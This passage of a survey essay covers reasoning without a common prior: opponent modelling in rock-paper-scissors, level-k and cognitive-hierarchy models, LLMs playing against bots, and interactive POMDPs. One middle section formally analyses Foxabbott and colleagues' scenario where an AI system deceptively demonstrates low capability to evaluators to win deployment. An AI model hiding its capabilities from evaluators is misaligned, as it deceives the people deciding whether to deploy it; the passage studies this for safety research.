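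Bob sees Alice's moves but not which step she is on. The program estimates the step with expectation maximisation, a method for fitting a model when some of its variables are hidden. It uses the current estimates to work out how likely each hidden explanation is, then revises the estimates to fit.

For example, suppose P gives rock 0.8 and the other two moves 0.1 each, and Alice plays scissors. She would do this 10% of the time if she were on step 0, always if she were on step 2, and never if she were on step 4. With the same starting probabilities as before, step 2 now has probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.04), or about 0.91, and the program shifts its estimate towards step 2. Gal and Pfeffer's program starts with random estimates, updates them after every round, and plays its best response to the latest ones. It estimates the probabilities in P in the same way.

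### The test against the 1999 programs

Gal and Pfeffer tested their program against the ten top contestants from the first competition, playing 10 matches of 3,000 rounds against each. It won every match. Its largest margins were against three contestants that predicted a definite next move from past play and ignored the possibility that the opponent was modelling them. It also beat two that tried to second-guess their opponents. Gal and Pfeffer conclude that their program could work out how many steps of reasoning its opponents were using.

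Two changes to the contestants limit what the result can show. Iocaine Powder normally switched to equilibrium play when it was losing, which could have stopped its losses from growing on average. Gal and Pfeffer turned this feature off because it would have kept them from testing whether their program could learn how Iocaine Powder reasoned. They also let every contestant use only the last 100 rounds of play. This was still more information than their own program had, since it used only four rounds, but the contestants' programmers had not designed them for such a limit.

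Gal and Pfeffer do not report results for a version of their program without the ladder. Such a version would use P in the same way but always assume that Alice was on step 0. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the winning margin came from modelling the opponent's reasoning and how much from quickly learning its habits.

### Level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models

Economists use similar ladders to explain how people play a game for the first time, when they have no past moves to learn from. In the level-k models published in 1995 by Rosemarie Nagel and by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, usually at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. Each player thinks that everyone else is exactly one level below.

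Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let players expect a mixture of lower levels. Write f(h) for the true share of players who reason h steps. A player who reasons k steps gives others who reason h steps, for every h below k, the probability

gₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)).

A player who reasons k steps gives zero probability to anyone else reasoning k steps or more. Camerer and colleagues assume that the share of players who reason h steps follows a Poisson distribution, f(h) = e^(−τ) τʰ / h!, so the modeller needs only one number, the average number of steps τ.

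Both models build in conflicting beliefs. If three players reason one, two and three steps, the first thinks the third chooses at random, while the second thinks the third may be reasoning one step, and both are wrong. These beliefs also cannot come from a common prior. When two players each reason at least one step, at least one of them faces an opponent who reasons as far or further, and that player gives this zero probability. A common prior would therefore have to give zero probability to any meeting between two players who reason at all.

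In a game that Camerer and colleagues discuss, many people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0. If step-0 players choose at random, their average is 50, so a player who reasons one step picks 33.3. The table shows how the two models differ beyond that step, using τ = 1.61, the median estimate from 24 data sets on this game.

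| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive-hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.5 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.6 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 21.9 |

For the second row, the cognitive-hierarchy player thinks that 38% of the others are on step 0 and 62% on step 1. It expects an average of 0.38 × 50 + 0.62 × 33.3 = 39.7 and picks two-thirds of that. If the whole population follows this model, the average guess is about 33 and the best guess is about 22. A player who reasons five steps guesses close to 22 because its beliefs leave out only the few players who reason five or more steps. The level-5 player in the other model guesses far too low because it thinks everyone else is on level 4.

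Both models are easy to compute because the strategies can be worked out one step at a time, starting from step 0, rather than all together as in a Nash equilibrium. But the predictions depend heavily on what step 0 does. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, if step 0 chooses each move with equal probability, every move has an expected payoff of 0 for a player on step 1. Camerer and colleagues assume that players choose evenly between equally good options, so step 1 also plays each move a third of the time, as does every later step. The steps in Gal and Pfeffer's ladder differ only because the ladder starts with P, which follows a pattern.

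### Disagreeing about how precisely others choose

In a cognitive hierarchy, anyone who reasons at least one step always chooses a best response. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009), in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, let players make mistakes, and let them disagree about how often others do. A player with precision λ chooses action j with probability

pⱼ = e^(λUⱼ) / (the sum of e^(λUₘ) over all actions m),

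where Uⱼ is the payoff it expects from j. A player with λ = 0 chooses at random. As λ grows, the player becomes more likely to choose its best option. Each player has its own λ and its own beliefs about everyone else's, and these need not come from a common prior. Everyone does know how a player with any given λ would behave.

This captures some disagreements about a third agent, but not the one in the joining game, where C loses 1 by helping A and B's venture and gets 0 by blocking it. C would help with probability 1/(1 + e^λ), which falls from 0.5 when λ is 0 to about 0.05 when λ is 3. A joins only if the probability of help is above 2/3, which no λ gives, because errors of this kind never make C's worse option more likely than its better one. To join, A must think C has different payoffs or follows a different procedure.

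In one version of the model, players correctly judge how common the lower precisions are but cannot imagine precisions above a limit, which rises with their own. The cognitive hierarchy is the extreme case in which precision, λ, can only be 0, γ, 2γ and so on, each player believes in only the values below its own, and γ grows without limit. Everyone above zero then chooses a best response, still thinking that the others are on lower steps.

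In 2004, Rogers and colleagues had 74 students play 17 games with known payoffs. The table compares how well four models fit the students' choices. The scores are calculated from the log-likelihoods in the 2008 version of the paper. Random guessing scores 0%, and a model given the actual frequency of every choice would score 100%.

| Model | Fitted separately to each game | One fit for all games |
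|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 82% | 33% |
| Same precision, correct beliefs | 71% | 50% |
| Different precisions, correct beliefs | 72% | 53% |
| Different precisions, each player underestimates others | 86% | 60% |

The cognitive hierarchy fits well when the modeller can choose a new τ for every game, but the estimates range from 0 to almost 14. This weakens Camerer and colleagues' suggestion that a value of about 1.5 would predict many games reliably. The last two models each have two adjustable numbers, so the difference between 53% and 60% is some evidence that players underestimate others. However, the two models also assume differently shaped distributions of precision, which could explain part of the difference.

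The students also played a betting game in which a common prior and common knowledge of rationality rule out any bet. Chance picks one of four equally likely states. The first player learns only which pair the state is in, 1 and 2 or 3 and 4. The second player recognises states 1 and 4, but cannot tell 2 from 3. If either declines to bet, both get 36 on average.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
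|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player's payoff from a bet | 67 | 7 | 55 | 19 |
| Second player's payoff from a bet | 3 | 63 | 15 | 51 |

In states 1 and 2, a first player who thinks the other bets at random expects (67 + 7)/2 = 37 from a bet that goes ahead, and so bets. But a rational second player declines in state 1, so the first player can get only 7 from a bet that goes ahead. If the first player realises this and declines, the second should decline in states 2 and 3, since a bet can then go ahead only in state 3. The first player should therefore also decline in states 3 and 4.

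In the experiment, second players bet about 45% of the time when they could not tell state 2 from state 3, and betting declined slowly over 25 rounds. The model in which players underestimate one another's precision fitted the data best. Such players can each expect to profit from the same bet, as A and B do in the joining game, even though they agree about the payoffs and the probabilities of the states.

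### Language models against simple programs

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six language models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) in 50-round matches against one another and against two simple bots. In the paper's terms, a player "upgrades" by switching to the move that beats its own last move, and "downgrades" by switching to the move that loses to it. The first bot usually repeats its move after a win and usually upgrades after a loss. The second usually downgrades after a win and usually repeats its move after a loss.

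On average, people won 2.0 more rounds than the first bot and 6.4 more than the second. The language models won 4.5 more rounds than the first bot but 6.4 fewer than the second. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, won about 20 fewer rounds than the second bot. Claude 3.7 was the only language model to beat the second bot, and it won by less than one round.

The models' habit of downgrading after a loss helps to explain the difference. Many of them did so more than 60% of the time. For example, a model that has just lost with paper against scissors would downgrade to rock. It then wins if the first bot repeats scissors, but loses again if the second bot downgrades to paper, and it will keep losing to the second bot as long as both keep downgrading. People adapted to the second bot by repeating their winning moves more often, but the models hardly changed how they played.

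In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) got better results from newer models. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B in 300-round games against 15 bots, and compared them with 411 people who had played the same bots. Some bots had a fixed rule for choosing a move based on the last round or so, which they followed 90% of the time. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one, then played the move that would beat it.

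The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the bots' patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B won less often as its games went on. Against the two hardest bots that looked for patterns, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than a random player would have, while the other three models won slightly more often. It is unclear how much of the contrast with the earlier study comes from better models, since Wang and colleagues also used different bots and games six times as long.

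To find out how the players might be choosing, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises short programs. They scored each program on its simplicity and on how well it predicted one group's next moves, then chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best. Every chosen program combined a part that learned which moves had worked well with a part that tracked the opponent's habits.

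The programs differed in how much they recorded about the opponent. The programs for people and GPT OSS 120B counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models kept separate counts for each possible previous move, in a table of nine numbers, and the program for GPT 5.1 used 27 numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest that these larger tables explain the stronger models' higher win rates.

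None of the programs allowed for an opponent that was modelling the player in return. Wang and colleagues therefore describe all the players, human and AI, as level-1. In Gal and Pfeffer's terms, the stronger language models had a better predictor P but reasoned at the same level as the weaker ones. This fits their weaker results against the bots that looked for patterns. Those bots best-responded to a prediction of the player's moves, so beating them consistently required at least one more step of reasoning.

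The players may be capable of more than this. The people had been told that the bots' strategies were fixed, and the language models' prompts were based on the same instructions. Players who believed this had little reason to wonder whether the bots were modelling them. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, because a program can predict moves well without working the way the player does. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's actual next move a probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for random guessing, so much of the model's play remained unpredictable.

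## An AI system that mistakes the purpose of its evaluation

Foxabbott and colleagues study an AI system that mistakes a human's honesty test for a test of dangerous capabilities. Unlike players of rock-paper-scissors, who may misjudge each other's reasoning but know which game they are playing, this system is wrong about the game itself.

### The honesty test and the capability test

The system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. It observes its own capability and then demonstrates either high or low capability, truthfully or not. The human then decides whether to deploy it. The real test and the test the system believes it is taking differ in what the human sees and what the human wants.

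| | Honesty test (real) | Capability test (what the system believes) |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | True capability and demonstration | Demonstration only |
| Human's payoff from deploying | 1 if the system is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capability is low, −5 if high |
| Human's payoff from not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| System's payoff | 1 if the human deploys it, −1 if not | The same |

In the honesty test, the human's best strategy is to deploy the system exactly when the demonstration matches the true capability. The system's best response is to be honest. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which the human always deploys the system.

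The capability test has a Nash equilibrium in which the system always demonstrates low capability and the human deploys it only if it does so. Because the system always gives the same demonstration, the human learns nothing from it and still assigns high capability a probability of 0.1. Deploying is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, more than the 0 from not deploying. Deploying would stop being worthwhile if the probability of high capability rose above 1/6.

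Suppose a system that follows the second equilibrium meets a human who follows the first. The system always demonstrates low capability, but the human deploys it only if it demonstrates its true capability. The human therefore deploys the system when its capability is low and turns it down when its capability is high. The system expects a payoff of 1 but gets 0.8 on average, and it would have got 1 by being honest.

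As Foxabbott and colleagues point out, these two strategies are not a Nash equilibrium of either game. In the honesty test, the system could gain by being honest. In the capability test, the human could not follow their strategy, because it depends on the true capability.

However, the honesty test has another Nash equilibrium that produces the same observable behaviour. Suppose the human also planned to turn down any highly capable system that was honest about its capability. A capable system would then gain nothing from honesty, so always demonstrating low capability would be a best response. The plan would reduce the human's payoff by 1 if a capable system were ever honest, but none ever is, and a Nash equilibrium can include bad plans for situations that never arise. An observer who saw only demonstrations and deployments could therefore mistake the system's false belief for a correct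 response to a human with this plan.

### A set of models, with beliefs about the set

An ordinary multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) can represent either test, but not the system's mistake about which test it is in. Foxabbott and colleagues represent the mistake with an incomplete-information MAID (II-MAID), which has three parts.

- A list of agents.
- A set of subjective MAIDs. Each consists of an ordinary MAID and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the whole set.
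- One member of the set that serves as the objective model.

The evaluation game needs only two subjective MAIDs.

| Model | Game | The human is certain of | The system is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (objective) | Honesty test | Honesty | Capability |
| Capability | Capability test | Capability | Capability |

These two rows specify the infinite belief hierarchy. For example, to find what the human thinks the system thinks the human believes, we start in the first row, where the human is certain of Honesty. In Honesty, the system is certain of Capability, and in Capability, the human is certain of Capability. So the human thinks the system thinks the human believes Capability. The real human therefore knows that the system is wrong, while the system thinks everyone agrees with it.

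Agents must also know their own beliefs, meaning that an agent can give positive probability only to models in which its beliefs are the same as its current ones. The system meets this condition because it is certain of Capability in both rows. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of the objective model.

No common prior p can produce these beliefs. A model's prior probability must equal the average probability that an agent gives it, weighted by p, and the system gives Honesty a probability of zero in both models:

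p(Honesty) = 0 × p(Honesty) + 0 × p(Capability) = 0.

In reality the human is certain of Honesty, and nobody can become certain of something by updating a prior that gives it probability zero.

Foxabbott and colleagues use the averaging equation as their consistency condition. The equation has a solution, which gives Capability probability 1. This solution is a common prior only in Bonanno and Nehring's weak sense, because it gives the real situation probability 0.

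### Why Nash equilibrium predicts too little

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that II-MAIDs are equivalent to a kind of tree-form game with incomplete information and no common prior. They convert each MAID in the set to a game tree, or each tree to a MAID, and leave the beliefs unchanged. Agents expect the same utility from matching strategies in both forms, so the two forms have matching Nash equilibria. An II-MAID therefore has a Nash equilibrium if the set of models is finite, every variable has finitely many values, and agents never forget what they have seen or done.

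In such an equilibrium, each agent chooses a strategy that maximises its expected utility, given its own beliefs about which model is true. A strategy must also cover situations that the agent thinks impossible, so the human's strategy has one part for the honesty test, where the human sees the true capability, and another for the capability test, where the human does not. The human is certain that this is the honesty test, so the second part does not affect the human's expected utility and can be anything. But the system is certain that this is the capability test, so it responds only to the second part.

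Suppose the second part tells the human to toss a coin. The system then expects the same payoff from every demonstration, so always demonstrating low capability is a best response, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Foxabbott and colleagues object that the system has no reason to expect a coin toss. The system thinks the human also believes this is a capability test, and would gain 0.4 on average by always deploying and 0.2 by tossing a coin. Nash equilibrium therefore allows the system to expect the human to act irrationally, even given the beliefs and aims it attributes to the human.

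The coin toss also makes almost any behaviour by the system a best response, including honesty and always demonstrating high capability. The real human would deploy the system every time if it were honest, but only 10% of the time if it always demonstrated high capability.

Bayesian equilibrium excludes the coin toss because it requires a best response from every type of every agent, including types that exist only in another agent's imagination, such as the human whom the system imagines. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that finite games in tree form have a Bayesian equilibrium, but they say that this equilibrium does not carry over to II-MAIDs, because it applies to the stage before agents have formed their beliefs.

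Kojevnikov and Song define Bayesian equilibrium without any such stage. They take each type's beliefs as given and require each type to act optimally given those beliefs. A modeller could impose the same requirement on an II-MAID, but II-MAID strategies depend only on an agent's observations and available actions. The modeller would therefore have to let two versions of an agent act differently if they shared these but had different beliefs. The evaluation game does not need this change, because the real human sees the true capability and the imagined human does not.

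### When an equilibrium exists without a common prior

A finite set of types guarantees a Bayesian equilibrium, but an infinite set may not. Kojevnikov and Song prove that an equilibrium exists for many infinite games under a condition they call absolute continuity of beliefs. The condition requires a reference distribution in which all players' types, and any facts that nobody observes, are independent. This distribution must give positive probability to every event that any type of any player gives positive probability to, but it does not have to match anyone's beliefs.

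Such a distribution always exists when the list of types is finite or countable. In the evaluation game, for example, we can give the real human and the imagined human probability 1/2 each. The condition can also hold for a continuum of types. Suppose each of two players has a number as their type, and each believes the other's number is normally distributed with a mean of half their own. If they assume different variances, no common prior fits their beliefs, but the condition still holds.

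The condition fails if both players see the same number between 0 and 1 and know that they do. A player who sees 0.3 is certain that the other has seen 0.3, and the same goes for every other number. The reference distribution would need to give each of uncountably many numbers a positive probability, which is impossible. A game that fails the condition may still have an equilibrium. But Kojevnikov and Song show that the condition fails in a game based on one that Hellman published in 2014, which has only two players with two actions each and no Bayesian equilibrium of the usual, measurable kind.

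The proof treats the reference distribution as a common prior. It multiplies each player's payoffs by the ratio of that player's actual beliefs to the reference distribution, which leaves every type's expected payoffs unchanged. If there are finitely many types and the reference distribution makes them equally likely, this is Myerson's conversion from inconsistent to consistent beliefs. Standard theorems then show that the converted game has an equilibrium, for example when payoffs are bounded and change continuously with the players' actions. Types with probability zero under the reference distribution may choose badly in this equilibrium. Kojevnikov and Song replace those types' choices with best responses, which doesn't affect anyone else because no player gives those types positive probability.

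The evaluation game has more than one Bayesian equilibrium, so the existence of an equilibrium does not determine what the system does. In one equilibrium, the system always demonstrates low capability. In another, it always demonstrates high capability, and the imagined human deploys it only if it does. In both, the demonstration carries no information, so deploying is worth 0.4 to the imagined human. The payoffs do not determine which demonstration the imagined human will trust.

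### Solving the game from the bottom up

Foxabbott and colleagues propose a different solution, which they call recursive best response. It requires a belief hierarchy of finite depth. In a model of depth 0, every agent but one follows a fixed policy, so the remaining agent has an ordinary decision problem. In a model of depth k, the agents have beliefs about models of depth k − 1 or lower. The modeller solves the lowest models first, then uses each solution as a fixed policy in the model above, until every agent in the objective model has a policy.

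The evaluation game becomes a model of depth 3.

| Depth | Whose model | Game | What it assumes about the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The objective model | Honesty test | Human uses the depth-2 model, system uses the depth-1 model |
| 2 | The human's | Honesty test | System uses the depth-1 model |
| 1 | The system's | Capability test | Human uses the depth-0 model |
| 0 | The human's, as the system imagines it | Capability test | System is always honest |

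The solution takes three steps.

1. At depth 0, the demonstration reveals the true capability. Deploying is worth 1 after a low demonstration and −5 after a high one, so the imagined human deploys only after a low one.
2. At depth 1, the system expects this. It gets 1 from a low demonstration and −1 from a high one, so it always demonstrates low capability.
3. At depth 2, the real human expects the system to do this. The human sees the true capability, and therefore deploys the system only when the demonstration is honest.

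This is the result described at the start, in which a capable system hides its capability and the human turns it down. The calculation does not use the 0.1 probability of high capability, because the imagined human learns the capability from an honest system and the real human sees it directly.

The solution that Foxabbott and colleagues propose guarantees that every agent with beliefs responds to them as well as it can, which is weaker than the common knowledge of rationality they say it guarantees. At depth 0, the imagined human does not treat the system as a maximiser, as Foxabbott and colleagues themselves suggest when they explain why that human expects honesty. So although the system is rational, it does not think the human believes it is.

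### How much depends on the fixed policy

An agent with a fixed policy has no beliefs in that model, and the other agents treat it as part of their environment. Fixed policies therefore let an II-MAID represent disagreement about how an agent decides.

In the joining game, A and B can share a set containing two kinds of model. In the first, C has a fixed policy of helping. In the second, C has its original payoffs and believes that A and B have joined, so C blocks in the solution. A and B also each model the other as joining. A gives the first kind probability 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, so both join. If C really follows its rule, the objective model also gives C the fixed policy.

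The fixed policy at the bottom strongly affects the result of the evaluation game. Suppose the imagined human expects the system to be honest with probability h, whatever its capability. After a low demonstration, deploying is worthwhile if 0.9h > 5 × 0.1(1 − h), that is, if h is above 0.36. After a high demonstration, it is worthwhile if 0.9(1 − h) > 5 × 0.1h, that is, if h is below 0.64.

| Honesty that the imagined human expects | When the imagined human deploys | What the system demonstrates | When the real human deploys |
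|---|---|---|---|
| Above 64% | After a low demonstration | Always low | When capability is low (90%) |
| Between 36% and 64% | Always | Anything | Whenever the system is honest |
| Below 36% | After a high demonstration | Always high | When capability is high (10%) |

The published result therefore holds if the system thinks that the human expects it to be honest more than 64% of the time. In the middle range, the system has no reason to hide anything, and recursive best response does not determine which demonstration it chooses. In the last row, the human rejects exactly the systems that the capability test was supposed to approve.

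The last two rows require that a low-capability system can pass for a capable one. The model allows this, but a real system that cannot solve a problem generally cannot demonstrate that it can. If we remove that option, a high demonstration proves high capability, so the imagined human never deploys after one. After a low demonstration, the probability of high capability is at most 0.1, below the limit of 1/6, so the imagined human deploys. The system therefore always hides high capability, whatever policy it thinks the human expects, and the prediction no longer depends on an arbitrary choice at the bottom of the hierarchy.

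The original version has another problem if we add more levels. Suppose the imagined human has worked out that the system will always demonstrate low capability. Deploying after a low demonstration is still worth 0.4, but this value now depends on the prior. If high capability had probability 0.2, deploying would be worth −0.2. A high demonstration has probability zero, so the imagined human can't use Bayes' rule to interpret one, and the best response to it is undefined.

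Foxabbott and colleagues try to prevent such gaps by requiring agents to be open-minded. For each observation an agent might make, it must give positive probability to some model that allows that observation. But under their definition, an observation is possible if the diagram allows it, even when the fixed policies give it probability zero. A modeller would need an extra rule for surprises, such as treating any unexpected high demonstration as honest. With that rule, the system would keep hiding high capability no matter how many pairs of levels we added.

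### Whether the earlier networks assume a common prior

Networks of influence diagrams use Mod nodes to record which block an agent thinks another is using. Foxabbott and colleagues say that these networks assume a common prior over types. They present dropping this assumption as a difference between the two frameworks, but give no argument for the claim. Gal and Pfeffer say the opposite, that it is natural to relax the common prior once a language can express different mental models.

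The formal definitions support Gal and Pfeffer. Every agent has its own Mod node for every decision in a block, and each node has its own probability table. The definition does not require different agents' tables to follow from one distribution. Gal and Pfeffer's proof that any Bayesian game converts to a network does not assume that the agents' beliefs are consistent either.

One of their baseball examples is a counterexample to the claim. Bob is certain that the runner is slow, and 80% sure that Alice is certain the runner is fast. If these beliefs came from a common prior that gave them positive probability, that prior would also give positive probability to the runner being slow while Alice is certain the runner is fast. But if Alice had conditioned on that prior, she could not have ruled out a slow runner.

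The evaluation game can also be written as a network, with one block for each test. In the honesty block, the system's Mod node for its own decision points to the capability block, where all the Mod nodes point back to that block. The system then plays an equilibrium strategy of the capability test, and the human responds to it in the honesty test. The coin toss is not an equilibrium in this network, because the human has payoffs in both blocks and has to choose well in each. The objection that Foxabbott and colleagues raise against Nash equilibrium in II-MAIDs therefore does not apply to the network. It still allows the system to demonstrate low capability every time or high capability every time.

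The disagreement may come from confusing a common prior with common knowledge of everyone's beliefs. Gal and Pfeffer mention the standard assumption that all agents in a Bayesian game know one another's type distributions. Foxabbott and colleagues make a similar assumption in their tree games, where everyone knows what each agent would believe in each state of the world. An agent can know another agent's probabilities without sharing them, as A and B do in the joining game.

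The two frameworks differ in other ways. A block must contain any decision that a Mod node attributes to it, whereas the MAIDs in an II-MAID can give an agent entirely different decisions. But a network records both what an agent should do and what it actually does, while a fixed policy in an II-MAID records only what the agent does.

### Writing the decision procedure into the model

In II-MAIDs, an agent either maximises its expected utility or follows a fixed policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) allows a much wider range of decision procedures. It adds a node to a MAID for each decision's strategy and one for each other variable's probabilities or payoffs. Arrows lead into a strategy node from whatever the agent considers when choosing that strategy.

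A rationality relation describes how the agent chooses. For each combination of values of the nodes that point into the strategy node, it lists the strategies the agent might adopt. Each list must contain at least one strategy, and can contain several if the agent is indifferent between them.

In the main example, a worker is hard-working with probability p and otherwise lazy. A firm's hiring system sees whether the worker went to university, but not whether the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. If nobody goes to university, hiring is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) and rejecting is worth −p, so the firm should hire if p is above 1/3. If the firm's relation is to choose a best response, it hires when p is 0.5 and rejects when p is 0.2. If its relation is a fixed rule to hire everyone, it hires at any p.

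When each agent makes one decision and chooses a best response, the sets of strategies that satisfy every relation are exactly the Nash equilibria. Hammond and colleagues note that a relation could instead make an agent choose at random or minimise its own utility.

In the joining game, an offer of payment for blocking changes the node for C's payoffs. C's relation depends on this node if C enjoys helping, but not if C follows a fixed rule. The model therefore represents the difference between the two procedures directly.

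However, A and B cannot disagree about which relation C has, because the definition gives each decision one relation, with no way to record whose view it represents. Hammond and colleagues also assume that all agents know the values of the nodes for probabilities and payoffs. They call this a common prior assumption and say that relaxing it would bring complications they do not address.

A modeller could still reproduce A's and B's choices by building their errors into their relations. Under its relation, A could best-respond as if C helped with probability 0.9, whatever C's actual strategy. B's relation could use 0.1 instead. Both would join, but the model would no longer represent their views of C as beliefs. If A then saw proof that C was a maximiser, nothing in the model would make A change its mind.

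A more direct approach would combine the two frameworks by giving each subjective MAID in an II-MAID its own set of rationality relations. A's models and B's models could then assign C different relations, and neither relation would have to be a fixed policy. Recursive best response would also need to change, since it currently treats every agent that has beliefs as a maximiser.

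## Planning and learning over repeated encounters

The human and the AI system in the last section met only once. Agents that meet repeatedly can correct their views of each other, but each has to account for the fact that the other is learning too.

### The other agent as part of the state

The standard model of one agent planning under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly. In each round the agent acts, the state may change, and the agent receives a reward and a noisy observation. It uses the observation to update its probabilities for the states. A POMDP can only represent other agents as random noise in how the state changes. A planner that treats C as noise never learns anything about C, because the distribution of the noise is fixed.

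*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) proposed the interactive POMDP, in which agent A plans over interactive states. Each is a pair (s, m), where s describes the physical world and m is a model of the other agent, C. There are two kinds of model.

- A subintentional model is a fixed behaviour, such as choosing every action with equal probability or running a small program that reacts to observations.
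- An intentional model is a type in Harsanyi's sense. It includes C's beliefs, options, senses and payoffs, and an optimality criterion, which specifies how C values rewards over time. C chooses optimally by that criterion, and its beliefs may cover models of A.

The rule-follower and the maximiser in the joining game are examples of the two kinds. With three agents, A's state also includes a model of B, which can contain B's beliefs about C. B has its own interactive POMDP, whose prior need not match A's. Neither POMDP specifies how C actually decides, so a simulation of all three agents must add that separately.

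Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that A cannot observe or directly change C's model. A can influence C's beliefs only by changing something that C observes.

### Updating beliefs about an agent that is also learning

Suppose A takes action a and then observes o. Its new probability for the interactive state (s′, m′) is

b′(s′, m′) = β × the sum over s, m and c of b(s, m) × P(c | m) × T(s′ | s, a, c) × O(o | s′, a, c) × L(m′ | m, a, c, s′).

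Here b is A's old belief, c is an action C might have taken, and P(c | m) is the probability of that action under model m. T is the probability that the world moves from s to s′, O is the probability that A observes o, and β makes the new probabilities add up to 1. These terms would also appear in an ordinary POMDP if A knew how C chose its actions.

The last term, L, is the probability that C's model changes from m to m′. To compute it for an intentional model, A carries out C's belief update for each observation C might have made. If C is also modelling A, that update contains another belief update, and so on. If the model is a fixed behaviour, A just adds the possible observation to C's record.

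The update changes C's beliefs but never its payoffs or its optimality criterion. A can therefore learn which kind of C it faces but cannot conclude that a maximiser has turned into a rule-follower.

### The tiger problem

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the framework with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. In each round, A and C each open a door or listen. A player gains 10 for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening. A player that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. It also hears a creak or silence, which has a 90% chance of correctly indicating what the other player did. Whenever anyone opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. Neither player's action directly affects the other's payoff.

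If a player with one round left believes the tiger is behind the left door with probability b, the expected reward for opening that door is 10(1 − b) − 100b. This is more than −1, the reward for listening, only if b is below 0.1. The player therefore opens the left door if b is below 0.1, opens the right door if b is above 0.9, and otherwise listens.

Suppose A and C both start with b at 0.5, and A knows that C does. C treats A as noise, assuming a 20% chance each round that A opens a door. A listens twice and each time hears a growl from the left and no creak, so it is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left. It knows that C listened too, but not what C heard.

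| What C heard | C's probability for left | A's probability that C heard this | What C does if one round is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.95 | 0.70 | Opens the right door |
| Left, right | 0.38 | 0.13 | Listens |
| Right, left | 0.62 | 0.13 | Listens |
| Right, right | 0.05 | 0.04 | Opens the left door |

A player using an ordinary POMDP would always expect C to open each door with probability 0.1 and to listen with probability 0.8. These are the probabilities for a C with one round left whose b is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also consider a three-round game in which A starts with no idea what C believes. After A listens once and hears a growl from the left and no creak, it expects C to listen with probability 0.966.

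These predictions improve A's expected payoff in games of two or more rounds. In a two-round game, the improvement comes entirely from knowing that C will plan differently when only one round is left. In a three-round game, keeping track of C's beliefs also helps. For example, a creak suggests that C has opened a door and moved the tiger, so A should disregard the growls it heard earlier. A may then open a door that it had thought was dangerous.

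### Nesting and its cost

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut off belief hierarchies at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats others as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models, and so on. A program solves the lowest level first, as in recursive best response. As in a cognitive hierarchy, agents expect others to reason only at levels below their own, so they can mispredict a more sophisticated opponent.

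If each level contains up to M models, solving a level-l problem requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With 10 models and three levels, that is about 1,000 POMDPs. Each one is hard to solve when the number of rounds is finite, and no algorithm can solve every case when the number of rounds is infinite.

The number of models also grows over time. In the tiger table, C began with one possible belief and had four after two rounds. If C kept listening, it could have more than a million after 20 rounds.

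Doshi, Zeng and Chen, in *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, represent the problem with interactive influence diagrams. These add a model node to an ordinary influence diagram. Each value of the node is a candidate model of C, and that model may be another such diagram. In the version for repeated encounters, a model update link connects each round's model node to the next round's. Doshi and colleagues describe the one-round diagram as a type of network of influence diagrams, the framework from the baseball example, and point out that those networks cover only games played once.

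A diagram saves computation when many variables are independent, but it does not stop the number of models from growing. Doshi and colleagues therefore group models with similar beliefs and keep a fixed number of representatives. A could merge the two middle rows of the tiger table without loss if one round were left, because C listens in both. Merging models that predict different actions introduces errors, and Doshi and colleagues prove a limit on the size of these errors with two agents.

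Other early methods each addressed only part of the difficulty. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) replaces A's full belief with a random sample of interactive states, which makes beliefs easier to handle but does not reduce the number of plans to compare. The method in *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) compares fewer plans, but the number of dimensions in its beliefs grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans.

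### What A and B learn from ten decisions

Suppose A and B watch how C responds to ventures started by other people. They think C either follows a rule under which it helps 80% of the time, or is a maximiser that helps 40% of the time because its costs vary. A gives the rule a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.1.

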